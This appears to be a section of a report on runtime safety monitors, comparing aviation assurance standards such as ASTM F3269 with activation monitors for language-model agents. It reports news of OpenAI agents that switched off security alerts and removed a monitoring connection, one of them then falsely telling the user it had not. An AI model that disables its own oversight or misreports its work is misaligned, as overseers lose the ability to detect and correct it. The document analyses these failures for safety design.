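Bensalem and colleagues discuss a similar problem in agents where several safety layers rely on one language model, so a single weakness in the model can make all the layers fail together. In their design, the system is safe only if every layer works, so simultaneous failures are no worse than separate ones. If three layers each fail in 1% of runs, the system fails in 1% of runs when the failures coincide and in up to 3% when they don't.

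For a controller and its monitor, correlated failures increase the risk, because an accident requires both to fail. If the controller makes a dangerous error in 1% of runs and the monitor independently misses 1% of these errors, one run in 10,000 is unsafe. If whatever causes the errors also hides them from the monitor, the rate rises to one in 100.

Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the lowest safety layer on a model of the physical system that shares no parameters with the language model. Using a different language model for each layer helps less, because leading models share much of their training data.

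Agents can also interfere with monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched Slack history, and it treated that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new version removed the monitoring connection to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not.

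Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that both incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not count them among its most severe. In each case, the agent had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI thinks this may be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

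Neither agent had to fool a detector. Even a perfect activation monitor would be useless if its alerts reached nobody, so the agent must not be able to change the monitor, its alerts or the switch. As a further precaution, the agent's tools could work only while they receive a regular signal from the monitor. Cutting the connection would then halt the agent, but halting is safe only at some points in a task.

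### What aviation standards require

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out a Simplex-style architecture, mainly for unmanned aircraft. It calls a component "assured" if there is enough evidence that its developers worked with sufficient rigour. Several of its mandatory requirements are difficult for an activation monitor to meet:

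| Requirement | Difficulty for an activation monitor |
|---|---|
| The monitor is an assured function | Engineers can check the code, but the evidence for the learned weights is statistical |
| It receives assured data | Activations come from the unassured controller |
| It evaluates the controller's output, the output after the switch, the aircraft's behaviour or a combination | Activations are not on this list |
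| It detects behaviour that indicates the aircraft will leave its safe state | A score predicts this only as well as the training data allow |
| The designer works out where the system is safe to use and allows it only there | Nobody can list all the inputs on which a probe works |

For the last requirement, the designer computes D_F, the operating points where some fallback works, and D_M, the points where some monitor can detect misbehaviour. Both need assurance at the design stage. The permitted region is the overlap,

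D = D_F ∩ D_M.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that if the overlap has gaps, the designer has to develop more monitors and fallbacks or rule out operation in those gaps. Their paper describes a draft of the standard, which several of them worked on. They add that the monitor needs the same level of assurance as the function it supervises, so if a failure of that function could be catastrophic, the monitor has to meet the most demanding level.

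F3269 lets a monitor use data from an unassured source after suitable checks. For a compass, software can check that the heading is between 0 and 360 degrees and that it changes consistently with other measurements of the aircraft's turn. An equivalent check on activations would be hard to design, because no physical law relates a neuron's value to an independent measurement.

False alarms get milder treatment. An acceptable false-alarm rate is a recommendation in F3269, whereas detecting dangerous behaviour is mandatory.

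An activation monitor could probably still be used on such an aircraft if the designer treated it as part of the untrusted controller. The controller would then request the fallback whenever the activation monitor detected a problem, and the assured monitor would check everything as before. This is the first arrangement again. It also lets developers upgrade the untrusted function after certification with few changes to the approval, which is one of the benefits ASTM intends.

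Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in 2021. Its objectives cover the intended operation, the safety assessment, data management, the learning process and the mitigation of remaining safety risks, and full certification requires all of them. A runtime monitor mainly addresses the last of these, so a developer who uses one would still have to do the work on data and training. Because an activation monitor is itself trained, an assessor could reasonably ask for the same evidence about its data and learning process.

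### The Collins Aerospace argument for a taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a complete argument of this type from the aerospace company Collins. The aircraft uses a neural network that reads camera images to follow the centreline. DO-178C, the usual software standard for aircraft, requires evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, so Collins accepts that the network may behave in unintended ways and argues that the architecture around it stops this from affecting safety.

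Three monitors estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline without using the network:

- The first adds up velocity measurements from GPS.
- The second finds the centreline in camera images with conventional software. The system uses it when GPS is unavailable or less accurate.
- The third adds up acceleration measurements and takes over if the other two are unavailable.

One program selects the monitor with the most confident estimate. Another uses this estimate to command the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt, depending on its position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

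The written argument rests on this architecture, on the diversity of the monitors, and on choosing responses that avoid needless stops. The team generated the selection and response programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct. Cofer adds that a separate tool checked the model of the whole architecture. The team tested the system with deliberately poor networks. One network, trained only on morning images, had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

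Cofer lists activation patterns as one possible basis for a monitor, alongside the network's inputs, its outputs and the state of the aircraft. In the demonstration, however, the safety argument relies on the position monitors. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, to help the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. This is a sensible use of a statistical monitor, provided the position monitors keep checking after the aircraft recovers, because a mistake would then usually just cause another stop.

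The three position monitors are less independent than they look. The camera monitor corrects the GPS position, and the acceleration monitor starts from an estimate by one of the other two, so an error in the camera monitor could spread to both. Fog would also affect both the camera monitor and the network. The argument works as well as it does because other instruments can measure the same quantity during taxiing. Cofer asks whether engineers can always find monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network, and for many tasks they may not be able to.

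### Where no state model exists

The case for activation monitors is strongest in systems that had no Simplex guarantee to lose, such as most language-model agents. Bensalem and colleagues point out that some classical safety methods need a model of the environment's dynamics, which isn't available for agents' environments, and that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance. They cite a benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% for safety.

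Companies already use such agents, and many have no verified monitor available. Their other options are a text monitor, a tired human reviewer or nothing. If an activation monitor stops 64% of unsafe actions with almost no extra computation, an assessor who rejects it for lack of a proof makes the system less safe.

This is a good reason to install the monitor, but not a good reason to give the agent more authority. The monitor still lets 36% of unsafe actions through. If the operator responds by allowing three times as many risky tasks, the total harm is 8% higher than without the monitor.

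The case also omits the parts of an agent's environment whose state can be checked. Ordinary software can check whether a backup exists, how much money the agent has spent and which servers use the new database table. It can block any deletion until it has confirmed that a copy exists, whatever the agent outputs and however normal its activations look. Such rules create small safe sets within a task that has no overall model.

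There are still many harms that no simple rule can describe, such as a misleading report or a subtle flaw in a program. An activation monitor's statistical evidence may be the best available for these harms. OpenAI warns that its monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and tells developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.
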